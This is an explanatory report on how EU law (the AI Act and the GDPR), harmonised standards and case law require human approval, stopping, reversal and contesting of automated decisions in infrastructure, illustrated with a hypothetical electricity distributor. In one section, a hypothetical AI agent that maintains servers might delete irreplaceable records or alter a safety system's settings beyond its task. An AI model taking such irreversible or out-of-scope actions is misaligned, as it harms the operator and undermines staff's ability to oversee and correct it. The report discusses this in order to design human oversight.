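# Human override of automated decisions in operational infrastructure: what regulators and standards require

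## What it means to override an automated decision, and who can require it

Operational infrastructure consists of the systems that keep essential services running, such as power, water, transport, telecoms, cloud computing and financial markets, together with the software that operates those systems. Much of that software makes automated decisions, which are choices with real effects that a machine makes and carries out without a person deciding the individual case. For example, a program may cut off a customer's supply or halt trading in a share. To override such a decision is to disregard, change or reverse it, and in the legal sense only a human can do so.

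Several bodies of law and a growing number of technical standards require operators to keep override possible, and most treat it as one part of human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The EDPS's definition of automated decision-making includes systems without AI, such as those that follow fixed rules or ordinary program logic. The EU AI Act, by contrast, covers only AI, and its main oversight duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk.

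### Four powers

People use the word "override" for several different things that someone might do about an automated decision. Four powers are worth keeping apart, because each needs its own equipment and its own procedure:

- to approve an action before the system takes it;
- to stop the system while it runs;
- to reverse an action after the system has taken it;
- to contest a decision, as the person whom it affects, and have a human look at it again.

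The operator's staff hold the powers to approve, stop and reverse. The overseer is the staff member who watches the system and steps in when needed. The power to contest belongs to an outsider, who has no access to the controls and may never have heard of the system. That person depends on a reviewer inside the organisation to re-examine the decision after it is challenged.

The AI Act's main oversight provision covers only override by staff. *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system in a safe state. For remote biometric identification systems, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The right to contest a decision comes chiefly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

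A safe state is the condition in which a halted system does no further harm. This condition is not always "off", because stopping a pump that keeps a mine dry soon causes harm.

A system can satisfy one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a water company might add a stop button to a program that shuts off non-paying customers. Pressing the button protects customers the program has not yet reached, but those already cut off stay without water until somebody turns the supply back on. Or the company might open an appeals desk but give its staff no access to the valves, so a customer could win an appeal and still have no water. If an auditor asks only whether "human override" exists, the company can truthfully say yes in both cases.

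Staff can also have formal authority over an automated decision but be unable or unwilling to exercise it properly. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Client advisers could change the category, but the EDPS recounts that heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of clear guidelines limited how much they used this power, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims from 2016 to 2019, made staff formally responsible for validating each debt notice. Management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees passed notices on without proper review. The written procedure would have looked acceptable in both countries, but the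 remedies differ because Poland's advisers lacked the means to use their power, while Robodebt's staff lacked the incentive.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Engineers and lawyers often describe oversight by where the human stands in relation to the machine's cycle of decisions. Three labels have become common in Europe through the 2019 guidelines of an expert group that the Commission set up, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page still lists all three as ways to achieve oversight. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in a legal newsletter, explains them by how deeply the human takes part:

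- With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish without a person's conscious involvement. The machine contributes and the person decides.
- With a human on the loop, the machine completes the process by itself while a person monitors it.
- With a human in command, a person decides when and how to use the system at all, and does not necessarily follow individual decisions.

In Principle illustrates the last of these with a system that decides employees' pay rises. The human in command never reviews individual rises and checks only that the overall results stay within an agreed level of parity.

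Labels such as "in the loop" are inexact. *Human Agency and Oversight*, which restates the 2019 guidelines, defines "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision, which is weaker than *In Principle*'s reading. A program that announces each action and proceeds unless somebody objects within a minute meets this definition, yet it will also proceed when nobody is watching. Military writers have added other terms. *Principles into Practice*, on the use of AI in the armed forces, describes a human "over the loop" who has strategic oversight but lacks granular control, and who may have less information on which to base an intervention. Anyone who finds one of these labels in a contract or compliance file should ask what the person can do and how long they have to do it.

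Roughly, a human in the loop (in the strict sense) has the power to approve. A human on the loop needs the power to stop, and usually the power to reverse, because the system has often already acted by the time a monitor notices a problem. A human in command can withdraw the system from service. None of these labels covers the power to contest, because all three describe the operator's staff, so a company may have a human in the loop for every decision and still give the people affected no way to challenge one.

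### Three systems at an invented electricity distributor

The following company and all its figures are hypothetical. The company distributes electricity to homes and businesses in one region and runs three automated systems.

System A checks for meter tampering by comparing each household's readings with expected use. It flags 300 households a day and disconnects them remotely through their smart meters.

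System B protects the network. When a line approaches overload, the system responds within seconds by switching power to other lines or shedding load, which means cutting supply to some customers to keep the rest of the network running.

System C is an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools and live systems to take a series of actions it chooses itself. It maintains the servers behind the control room by installing updates, moving workloads and editing configuration files, and makes 2,000 of these changes a day.

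For System A, the power to contest matters most. The distributor could also require human approval, since a suspected theft doesn't need a response within seconds. At 15 minutes per case, 300 cases a day would take 75 hours, or the full shifts of ten people, which is expensive but possible. But the approver sees the same meter data as the machine and is liable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The fact that would clear a household is often missing from the company's records, and only the household can supply it. For example, the house may have stood empty for three months, the owner may have installed solar panels, or the meter may be faulty. Even if 95 flags in 100 are correct, the system cuts off 15 innocent households a day, about 5,500 a year.

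Contesting has limits here too. Customers can contest a disconnection only after the power is off, which is too late for someone who depends on a medical device at home, so the distributor has good reason to require approval before disconnecting such customers, whatever it does for the rest. Customers also have to know that there is a decision to contest. The EDPS warns that people are not always aware that an automated system has made a decision about them, and a household without power may assume there is a fault in the street. The notice of disconnection therefore has to give the reason and explain how to reach a reviewer, who must be able to order a reconnection.

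For System B, override means the power to stop the system. Requiring approval would not work, because the line would overload before anyone had read the request. Reversal has some value because control-room staff can restore supply, but they cannot undo the outage. A customer who loses power for twenty minutes along with the whole district would gain little from an individual review.

A person can notice that System B is behaving wrongly over several minutes, for instance because a broken sensor reports overloads that do not exist, and take it out of service before it sheds more load. This fits the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in a passage the EDPS quotes, that no operator can check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly, so the operator can only judge at "some meta level" whether its decisions are acceptable. Switching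 System B off altogether would leave the lines exposed to real overloads, so a better safe state freezes the network in its present arrangement and keeps simpler automatic protection, such as relays, in place. Overseers also have to know the system well enough to recognise the fault. The EDPS attributes two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, partly to pilots who hesitated or struggled to override an automatic control that neither their training nor the aircraft had made clear to them.

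System C depends mainly on reversal because its agent makes too many changes for staff to approve each one. It makes 2,000 a day, or one every 43 seconds. If each took 15 minutes to review, the distributor would need 500 hours of work a day, the shifts of about 67 people. Most of the changes are harmless, and many are easy to undo if the distributor has kept a record of each change and a copy of the earlier state. But a bad change may show no symptoms for days, and by then thousands of later changes have been built on it. Staff then need to find the bad change and reverse it without breaking everything that depends on it.

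For System C, the power to stop the agent is almost as important as the power to reverse its changes, since an agent that keeps working while people repair its mistakes may well repeat them. Some changes can't be reversed. If the agent deletes the only copy of the switching records, there is no earlier state to restore, so the only useful power is to approve or refuse the deletion beforehand. Reversal is suitable for most of the agent's work, but the distributor has to identify in advance the small share that can't be undone.

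### Who can require these powers

Four kinds of document ask operators for human override, and they differ a good deal in force.

A statute binds the parties it names, and regulators and courts can enforce it. The GDPR already applies. The AI Act applies in stages, and the European Parliament and the Council postponed its duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

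The AI Act is binding, but it leaves some doubt about who must ensure human oversight. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but In Principle points out that no article states outright that deployers must then have someone do so. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and "assign human oversight" to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In Principle concludes that deployers must have oversight, although the literal text might govern only whom they choose if they decide to have it. It reasons that the instructions must themselves describe the oversight measures, and that the Act's preamble treats oversight as necessary to reduce the risks. This conclusion is more convincing than the literal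 reading, because a duty to assign oversight to competent people makes little sense if the deployer may assign it to nobody. A deployer could still dispute the duty if the provider left oversight out of its instructions.

Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The European Ombudsman traces this approach to 1985, when the EU began to confine its product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the rest to European standards. The Commission requests a standard, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft and publish it, and the Commission checks it against the law. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Only the citation has legal effect. Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, a system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. According to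 the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to disprove conformity. A provider may choose another method, but then it has to demonstrate conformity itself.

How far a standard has progressed therefore matters a great deal. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced a quality management standard, the first in support of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert records that it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. The standard on human oversight is further behind. The German standards institute DIN published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and took comments until 7 October. Its table of contents lists separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for the transition to a safe state. Another clause covers cases like System B's, in which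 real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A designer can learn from the draft, but following it creates no presumption of conformity. The Parliament and the Council gave slow progress on standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

Official guidance explains how an authority understands the law but creates no new duties. The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on oversight. These guidelines carry some indirect weight because the amended Act requires member states to take them into account when they lay down and enforce penalties. Other official papers carry less weight. The EDPS states that its paper on oversight offers no legal interpretation, so an operator can use it to find weaknesses in a procedure but not as proof of compliance.

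An audit framework is a set of criteria against which an auditor examines an organisation. It is usually binding because a customer, an insurer or a parent company requires the certificate by contract. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An international standard has no special status under the AI Act unless the European bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it. The same applies to the draft international guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which DIN lists under *Information technology* (2025). The Commission states that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and it asked for a new European standard for that reason. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may satisfy a distributor's customers, but a regulator can still ask the distributor to show that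 somebody can stop System B.

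## Working out which rules apply to a system

An operator can find the rules for an automated system by asking six questions in order:

1. Does the system make decisions about identifiable people that affect them significantly?
2. Is the system AI in the legal sense?
3. Is it a safety component of critical infrastructure, in the hands of an organisation that a member state has designated as critical?
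4. Is it part of a product that EU safety law regulates?
5. Which regulator and which country's law cover the operator's sector?
6. From what date do the rules apply?

A system can fall under several laws at once, so the other questions still apply after one is answered yes. The question about people comes first because the GDPR's right to contest certain fully automated decisions already applies to all kinds of software. The remaining questions mostly concern the AI Act and staff's power to override automated decisions.

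### Whether the system is AI, and what it is for

The AI Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that many automated decision-making systems fall outside this definition. The definition excludes a relay that trips at a fixed current but probably covers a load-shedding program trained on records of past faults.

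Classification then depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider whose advertising promotes high-risk uses cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding those uses in its terms of service. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. For example, a distributor that buys a demand-forecasting program and connects its output to the switches on the network may have to build in human oversight itself. Under the amended Act, the original provider must supply documentation and technical help unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system, so the distributor should read the supplier's terms before making the connection.

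### Safety components in critical infrastructure

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone AI system high-risk, and its second point covers critical infrastructure. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines explaining this and the other entries. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

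The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. In September the *Critical Infrastructure* page of the European Commission's AI Act help desk still referred to draft guidelines. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. An operator that classifies a system now should record which version it used and check the result against the final text.

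*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, identifies three conditions in the draft, all of which must be met. The system must be intended as a safety component. It must help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or a supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The organisation using it must be a "critical entity", meaning that a member state has identified it as one under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on keeping essential services running.

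For the first condition, the European Commission asks whether the system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks of physical harm to people or property. It recognises six safety functions:

- detecting situations that may lead directly to physical harm, such as abnormal behaviour in a plant;
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection whose neglect may lead directly to such harm;
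- preventing harm, for example by blocking a start-up when something looks abnormal;
- controlling or limiting harm by adjusting how the infrastructure runs;
- mitigating the consequences of harm, for example by triggering a safe stop;
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

Tools that only inform, organise or optimise fall outside. So do tools used solely for cybersecurity, and components that guard only against non-physical harm, such as an infringement of someone's rights. The Commission also wants assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm anyway. Its examples show roughly where it draws the line:

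| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Handling of trouble tickets; prediction of network load |
| Road traffic | Traffic lights that adjust to traffic; detection of heavy objects on weak bridges | Traffic analysis that does not itself change the signals |
| Water | Pressure sensors; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
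| Gas | No example | Predictive maintenance of pipelines that have independent safety systems |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Perimeter surveillance; anomaly detection that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; outage warnings to the control room; checks on photographs of installed meters |

Some of these examples are hard to reconcile. Detecting a need for maintenance is one of the six functions, yet both of the Commission's examples of predictive maintenance, for roads and for gas pipelines, are not high-risk, probably because other safeguards exist in both cases. The same anomaly detection software for electricity grids could fall into either category. It is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when an operator checks the anomalies and the system merely "enriches"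 the decision.

The classification of the outage warning tool is also doubtful. The European Commission reasons that a false warning would cause no outage, but it does not discuss a missed warning in a control room that has come to rely on the tool. In its chapter on regulated products, the Commission counts false negatives, such as missed warnings, among the failures that can make a system a safety component.

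In July the European Parliament and Council made the narrow reading harder to defend by adding three paragraphs to Article 6 of the Act, two of which settle what counts as a safety component. The first excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks, such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. The second provides that a system still qualifies if its failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety", even if the first paragraph would otherwise exclude it. The draft guidelines predate this text and count a system as a safety component only if it performs one of the six functions. Recital 55 in the Act's preamble supports the draft, since it describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect physical integrity. But a recital cannot override an article, and the two new paragraphs apply throughout the Act. An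 operator should therefore ask both what the system is meant to protect and what would happen if it failed.

The third condition is the Commission's own interpretation, and a court might reject it. The AI Act borrows its definition of critical infrastructure from the resilience directive. The Commission paraphrases that definition as covering assets and systems necessary for an essential service, without mentioning whether a state has designated the owner, but concludes that only designated entities count. McCann FitzGerald notes that, under this reading, the same system falls outside the high-risk class when a non-designated company uses it.

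Providers have to classify a product before they sell it, but may not know whether a customer has been designated as a critical entity. The Commission says that a provider may choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that a critical entity can demand compliance in its purchasing contract without disclosing its status. Any infrastructure operator, designated or not, can also use its contract to ask for a working stop function where the Act doesn't require one.

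### Why a human in the process does not change the class

According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk even if a person approves its output, though operators sometimes assume otherwise. Classification depends on the system's purpose and area of use, which human involvement does not change. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also be a reason to classify a system as not high-risk.

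Human involvement can matter indirectly, through an exemption in Article 6(3) that the Commission calls the filter. A provider may exempt a system that falls under Annex III if the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
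- performs a preparatory task for a later assessment.

A provider can never use the filter for a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their behaviour or reliability. The provider assesses its own system, but must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database.

The filter's exceptions will seldom apply to infrastructure systems. McCann FitzGerald observes that a system which directly protects physical infrastructure does more than the supportive tasks the filter covers. The Commission states that none of the exceptions applies to its fire alarm example. A tool also does not count as preparatory merely because an engineer makes the final decision. If it gives a specific recommendation on the case, the Commission considers its role decisive.

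Yet the Commission itself relies on human involvement in some of its electricity examples. It leaves the outage warning system out of the high-risk class partly because the system does not act by itself and only gives the control room more options. Here human involvement affects whether the system has a direct safety function, a question that comes before the filter. A provider might therefore argue that almost any advisory tool falls outside the high-risk class. That argument would be weak where the operator has only seconds to follow the advice or has no other source of information, because the person then adds little protection.

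### Regulated products and the removal of machinery

A system outside Annex III may still be high-risk under Article 6(1), which sets two conditions. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, and that product must require a third-party conformity assessment. These laws cover lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, equipment for explosive atmospheres, railways and aircraft, among other things. Following harmonised standards may allow a manufacturer to assess its own product, but this does not exempt the AI from the high-risk class.

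For these products, the European Commission examines the consequences of failure as well as the intended function. Its example is an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the system is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. Cybersecurity tools can qualify here too if their failure could endanger people or property.

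Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk systems in Section A products. For Section B, which includes aviation and rail, they apply only through each sector's own laws. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Act's rules on human oversight no longer apply directly to AI that is classified as high-risk because it forms part of a machine. The Commission must instead write matching health and safety requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI exist under that regulation, a manufacturer may rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

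The European Parliament and Council justified the move by citing overlaps between the two regulations and the need for a simpler framework. Manufacturers would follow one set of safety rules, and the new requirements must give protection consistent with the AI Act. The argument against the move is that the wording of the replacement rules now depends on the Commission.

The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over also omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people. The list does include the design requirements, including human oversight, and the provider's duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring and incident reporting. A waterworks could therefore receive an AI-controlled machine that a person can stop, but have no duty under the AI Act to appoint that person. Workplace safety law may fill part of this gap, but it mainly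 protects the people who work near the machine, and customers who depend on its output also need protection.

Some machinery may also be a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as an AI-controlled pump in a designated company's drinking water network. The recitals of the amending regulation explain which assessment procedure applies when a Section A product also falls under Annex III, but they do not address this overlap for machinery. Until the Commission clarifies this, the operator of such a pump would be prudent to assume that the Annex III duties apply to it directly.

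### Regulators, countries and dates

A single company may answer to several authorities. For an electricity distributor, the data protection authority handles decisions about households, the national market surveillance authority enforces most of the AI Act, and the energy regulator applies the rules on supply and disconnection. If one company or group supplies both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, the European Commission's AI Office generally supervises that provider, with exceptions for some sectors. A customer outside the group remains under national supervision. The Commission excludes safety components in nuclear energy production from the electricity class, so most rules for nuclear operators come from elsewhere. Components in the electrical part of a nuclear plant may still fall within the class.

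The country matters even within the EU, because each member state designates its own critical entities. If the Commission's third condition stands, two similar distributors on either side of a border could use the same program, but only one would be using a high-risk system. This fits poorly with the Commission's statement in the same draft that classification has a uniform effect in all member states.

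Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Accounts differ on when the legislature adopted the regulation because the Parliament settled its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, which EUR-Lex lists as the date of signature. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

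If a provider placed a system on the market or put it into service before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that this protection covers the type and model, so one lawful sale before that date also protects later, unchanged units of the same model. A distributor could buy a new unit of an unchanged 2027 model in 2030 and still have no duty under the Act to oversee it. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for systems already in use, but the July regulation has superseded that date.

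The rule for existing systems reduces the cost of change, but it also gives operators a reason to install systems early and leave them unchanged. An auditor should therefore ask when the first unit of the model went on sale and request a record of design changes since then. The date the operator bought its unit doesn't determine which rules apply.

### Classifying Systems A, B and C

Households that the hypothetical distributor's System A disconnects for suspected meter tampering may have a right to contest the decision, because the system makes decisions about identifiable customers and losing electricity affects a household significantly. This holds whether the system uses AI or a fixed threshold.

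Under the AI Act, System A is probably not high-risk. It protects the company against theft, which is not a safety function. The closest alternative in Annex III is law enforcement, but in a European Commission example, an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf. A distributor looking for stolen electricity is in a similar position. The answer could change if the provider also sold the program as a way to prevent fires from tampered wiring, because sales material helps define the intended purpose.

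There is a strong case that System B, which switches power and sheds load to prevent overloads, is high-risk if it uses AI and the distributor is a designated critical entity. It controls the network to prevent physical damage, and it acts without waiting for a person. The Commission tells assessors to consider backups, and relays might protect the lines if System B failed, but they would not help if it malfunctioned by cutting off a district for no reason, which could endanger people who depend on medical equipment. The distributor should prepare for 2 December 2027, unless the model was on the market before then and its design has not changed significantly.

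System C is the hardest to classify. An agent that updates servers resembles the operational tools that the Commission excludes, and most of its 2,000 daily changes have nothing to do with safety. But its classification depends on what it can access. If it can change System B's settings, it may be controlling another system that performs a safety function, which is the last of the six functions. If it can disable the control room during an emergency, the new rule on dangerous failures may apply. The distributor could reduce the uncertainty and make the network safer by denying the agent access to System B's settings and the control room.

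### Whether the exclusions go too far

The main objection to this scheme is that it ties the duty of human override to physical safety, although many operational decisions cause other kinds of harm. System A may cut off 15 innocent households a day without being high-risk. Those households can turn to the GDPR, but a bakery that trades as a limited company generally cannot, because the GDPR protects natural persons. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act therefore gives the bakery a human review of its disconnection, and it has to rely on energy regulation, its contract or the courts. If System C deletes a company's billing records, the loss may be severe, but the AI Act's override duty applies only if the agent is a safety component.

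The case for applying high-risk status narrowly is that, besides a stop button, it requires a provider to manage risks, prepare technical documentation, run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment. These requirements would make little sense for a program that checks photographs of newly installed meters. A person who reads a demand forecast can already override it by ignoring it. The European Parliament and Council feared that the original definition of a safety component would extend the high-risk class further than the risks justified.

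This defence is convincing for tools that only inform people. It is much weaker for systems that act, because nobody can ignore a disconnection that has already happened. The Act could have imposed a lighter duty, limited to stopping and reversing, on systems outside the high-risk class that carry out consequential decisions, but it does not. The Commission can propose some fixes, since it must review the Annex III list every year and may add new uses that meet the Act's conditions. Until then, an operator that wants staff to be able to stop System A or reverse its disconnections will have to set that rule itself.

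## When EU law lets a person contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR contains the right to contest an automated decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of a person's behaviour on automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea beyond the courts, and it has applied under the GDPR since 2018.

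Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Three exceptions allow such decisions. A company that relies on either of two of them, contract or consent, must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), interpreted this wording as a prohibition, although it reads like a right that someone has to invoke. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023. A company must therefore qualify for an exception before it switches the system on, whether or not anybody objects.

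The right to contest applies only where an exception in Article 22 allows a fully automated decision on condition that a person will re-examine it on request. If an employee genuinely makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply and gives the customer no right to have it re-examined. If the decision is fully automated and no exception applies, it is unlawful, and the customer can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

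### What counts as a decision

The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in SCHUFA (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to other businesses. A lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to give them access to the data it held and to correct entries that seemed wrong. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

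The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result, as lawyers at the firm Covington explain in Privacy Laws & Business (2025). The Court was concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision.

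The ruling also matters to infrastructure operators that buy scores from other firms. Suppose that System A, which disconnects households for suspected meter tampering, relied on scores from an outside analytics firm. If the distributor disconnected nearly every household above a certain score, the analytics firm would probably be making Article 22 decisions itself, even though it doesn't carry out the disconnections. The Covington lawyers add, based on another ruling, Nacionalinis (C-683/21), that a vendor and its customer may be joint controllers, both responsible for the processing under the GDPR, if they determine its purposes and means together. Even if a supply contract assigns all responsibility to one side, the other may therefore still have to answer a household's complaint.

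A decision can fall under Article 22 without any scoring. The Covington lawyers repeat the standard example of speeding fines based purely on speed-camera evidence. These fines are automated decisions but do not necessarily involve profiling.

The decision must also have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on the person. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual position, as when a company cancels a contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, and the GDPR's preamble gives only two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and recruitment without any human intervention. Disconnection qualifies on either ground, because it suspends a service that the household has a right to receive and may leave the home without heating. A program that decides which street's meters to inspect first would not qualify. A program that caps a household's power at a low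 level is a less clear case, but a cap that prevents cooking or heating would probably qualify.

### When human involvement is real

A company can keep a decision outside Article 22 by having an employee make it, but the employee has to do more than confirm the machine's output. The Working Party's guidelines, which the EDPB endorsed in 2018, rule out token reviews. Under them, the employee should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

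The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on this question on 4 April 2023, in cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber's software had flagged several drivers for suspected fraud, and the company had deactivated their accounts. Uber argued that these were human decisions because a specialist team in Kraków had looked at the alerts. A lower court had accepted that argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic. Nobody had heard the drivers' side before they lost access to their work. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how it used "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles" to manage its drivers.

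The Dutch data protection authority later examined Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 drivers in France. It handled the case because Uber's European head office is in Amsterdam. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) describes a system that could suspend drivers automatically for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and deactivate them permanently if the ratings stayed low. In August 2026 the authority announced a fine of €824,990,000. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* attributes the fine to breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people under Article 13. Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) calls it the second-largest penalty under European privacy law.

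Reports of the case differ on how much human review Uber had, which matters for other operators. Xinhua writes that Uber lacked "adequate" human review, while *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) says there was none. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions "first", so a later appeal to a human does not make the original decision a human one. Uber has appealed, and the courts may take a different view.

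Italy's data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group. The first fine, €2.6 million in 2021, concerned software that rated riders and used the ratings to allocate work. Riders had no procedure for obtaining human intervention or contesting the results. The second fine, €5 million in 2024, came in a case covering more than 35,000 riders. That investigation followed the death of a rider in a road accident during a delivery. After he died, the company's system sent a standard message deactivating his account.

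These cases concern workers, but the same article protects households. If one of the distributor's employees processed all 300 of System A's daily flags in an hour, each would get twelve seconds, and the distributor would struggle to show that the employee was making the decisions. Its own records might also count against it. Assuming 15 of the 300 households are innocent, a log in which staff approve every disconnection for months would suggest that they are not checking. None of the rulings sets a minimum time per case or share of reversals, so an operator cannot calculate in advance how much review is enough, but it can keep evidence of what its staff looked at, whether they asked the household for an explanation and how often they changed the outcome.

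### Finding an exception for System A

As designed, System A disconnects households without an employee's decision, so the distributor needs one of the three exceptions.

The first possibility is that the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. This requires a contract between the household and the distributor, but in some electricity markets the household's supply contract is with a separate retailer. The distributor would also have to show that the automated decision is necessary. The Working Party interpreted this strictly, so an automated decision is not necessary if the company has another effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. Ten employees could check System A's cases, so on this view the distributor probably cannot rely on the contract.

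EU or national law may authorise the decision instead. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a possible reason for such a law, so a national energy act could permit automatic disconnection for tampering. A general power to disconnect customers who steal electricity may not be enough, because the law has to authorise the automated decision itself and contain suitable safeguards. The right to contest in Article 22(3) covers only the contract and consent exceptions, so the remedies of a household disconnected under such an act depend largely on the act's safeguards.

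Explicit consent is the least promising route. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, but a household that dislikes the terms cannot switch to another local network. A household could also withdraw its consent at any time, and one that was stealing electricity would have a strong reason to.

The distributor might also argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing theft. That interest may justify analysing meter data, but the Covington lawyers point out that it is not an exception to Article 22. An auditor should therefore look for two separate legal grounds in the file, one for using the data and one for automating the decision.

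Article 22(4) forbids fully automated decisions based on health data and other sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest. A distributor may keep a register of customers who depend on medical devices at home. If System A used the register to decide automatically whom to disconnect, this stricter rule would apply. A safer design uses the register only to send these customers' cases to an employee, who decides.

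If the distributor finds an exception that carries the right to contest, the GDPR's general deadline gives it one month to answer a request, which it can extend by two more in complex cases. That is far too long for a household without electricity, though it may be tolerable for someone refused a phone contract. The household's protection therefore has to come from national supply rules or a shorter deadline in the distributor's own procedure.

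### The right to an explanation

People can rarely contest a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it. Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, a company must tell people that it makes automated decisions of this kind about them. Under Article 15, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

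The Court of Justice explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile network operator had refused someone a phone contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the person asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet withheld part of the answer, calling it a trade secret.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. It tied the explanation to the purpose of Article 22, since people cannot effectively contest an automated decision without knowing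 the reasons for it.

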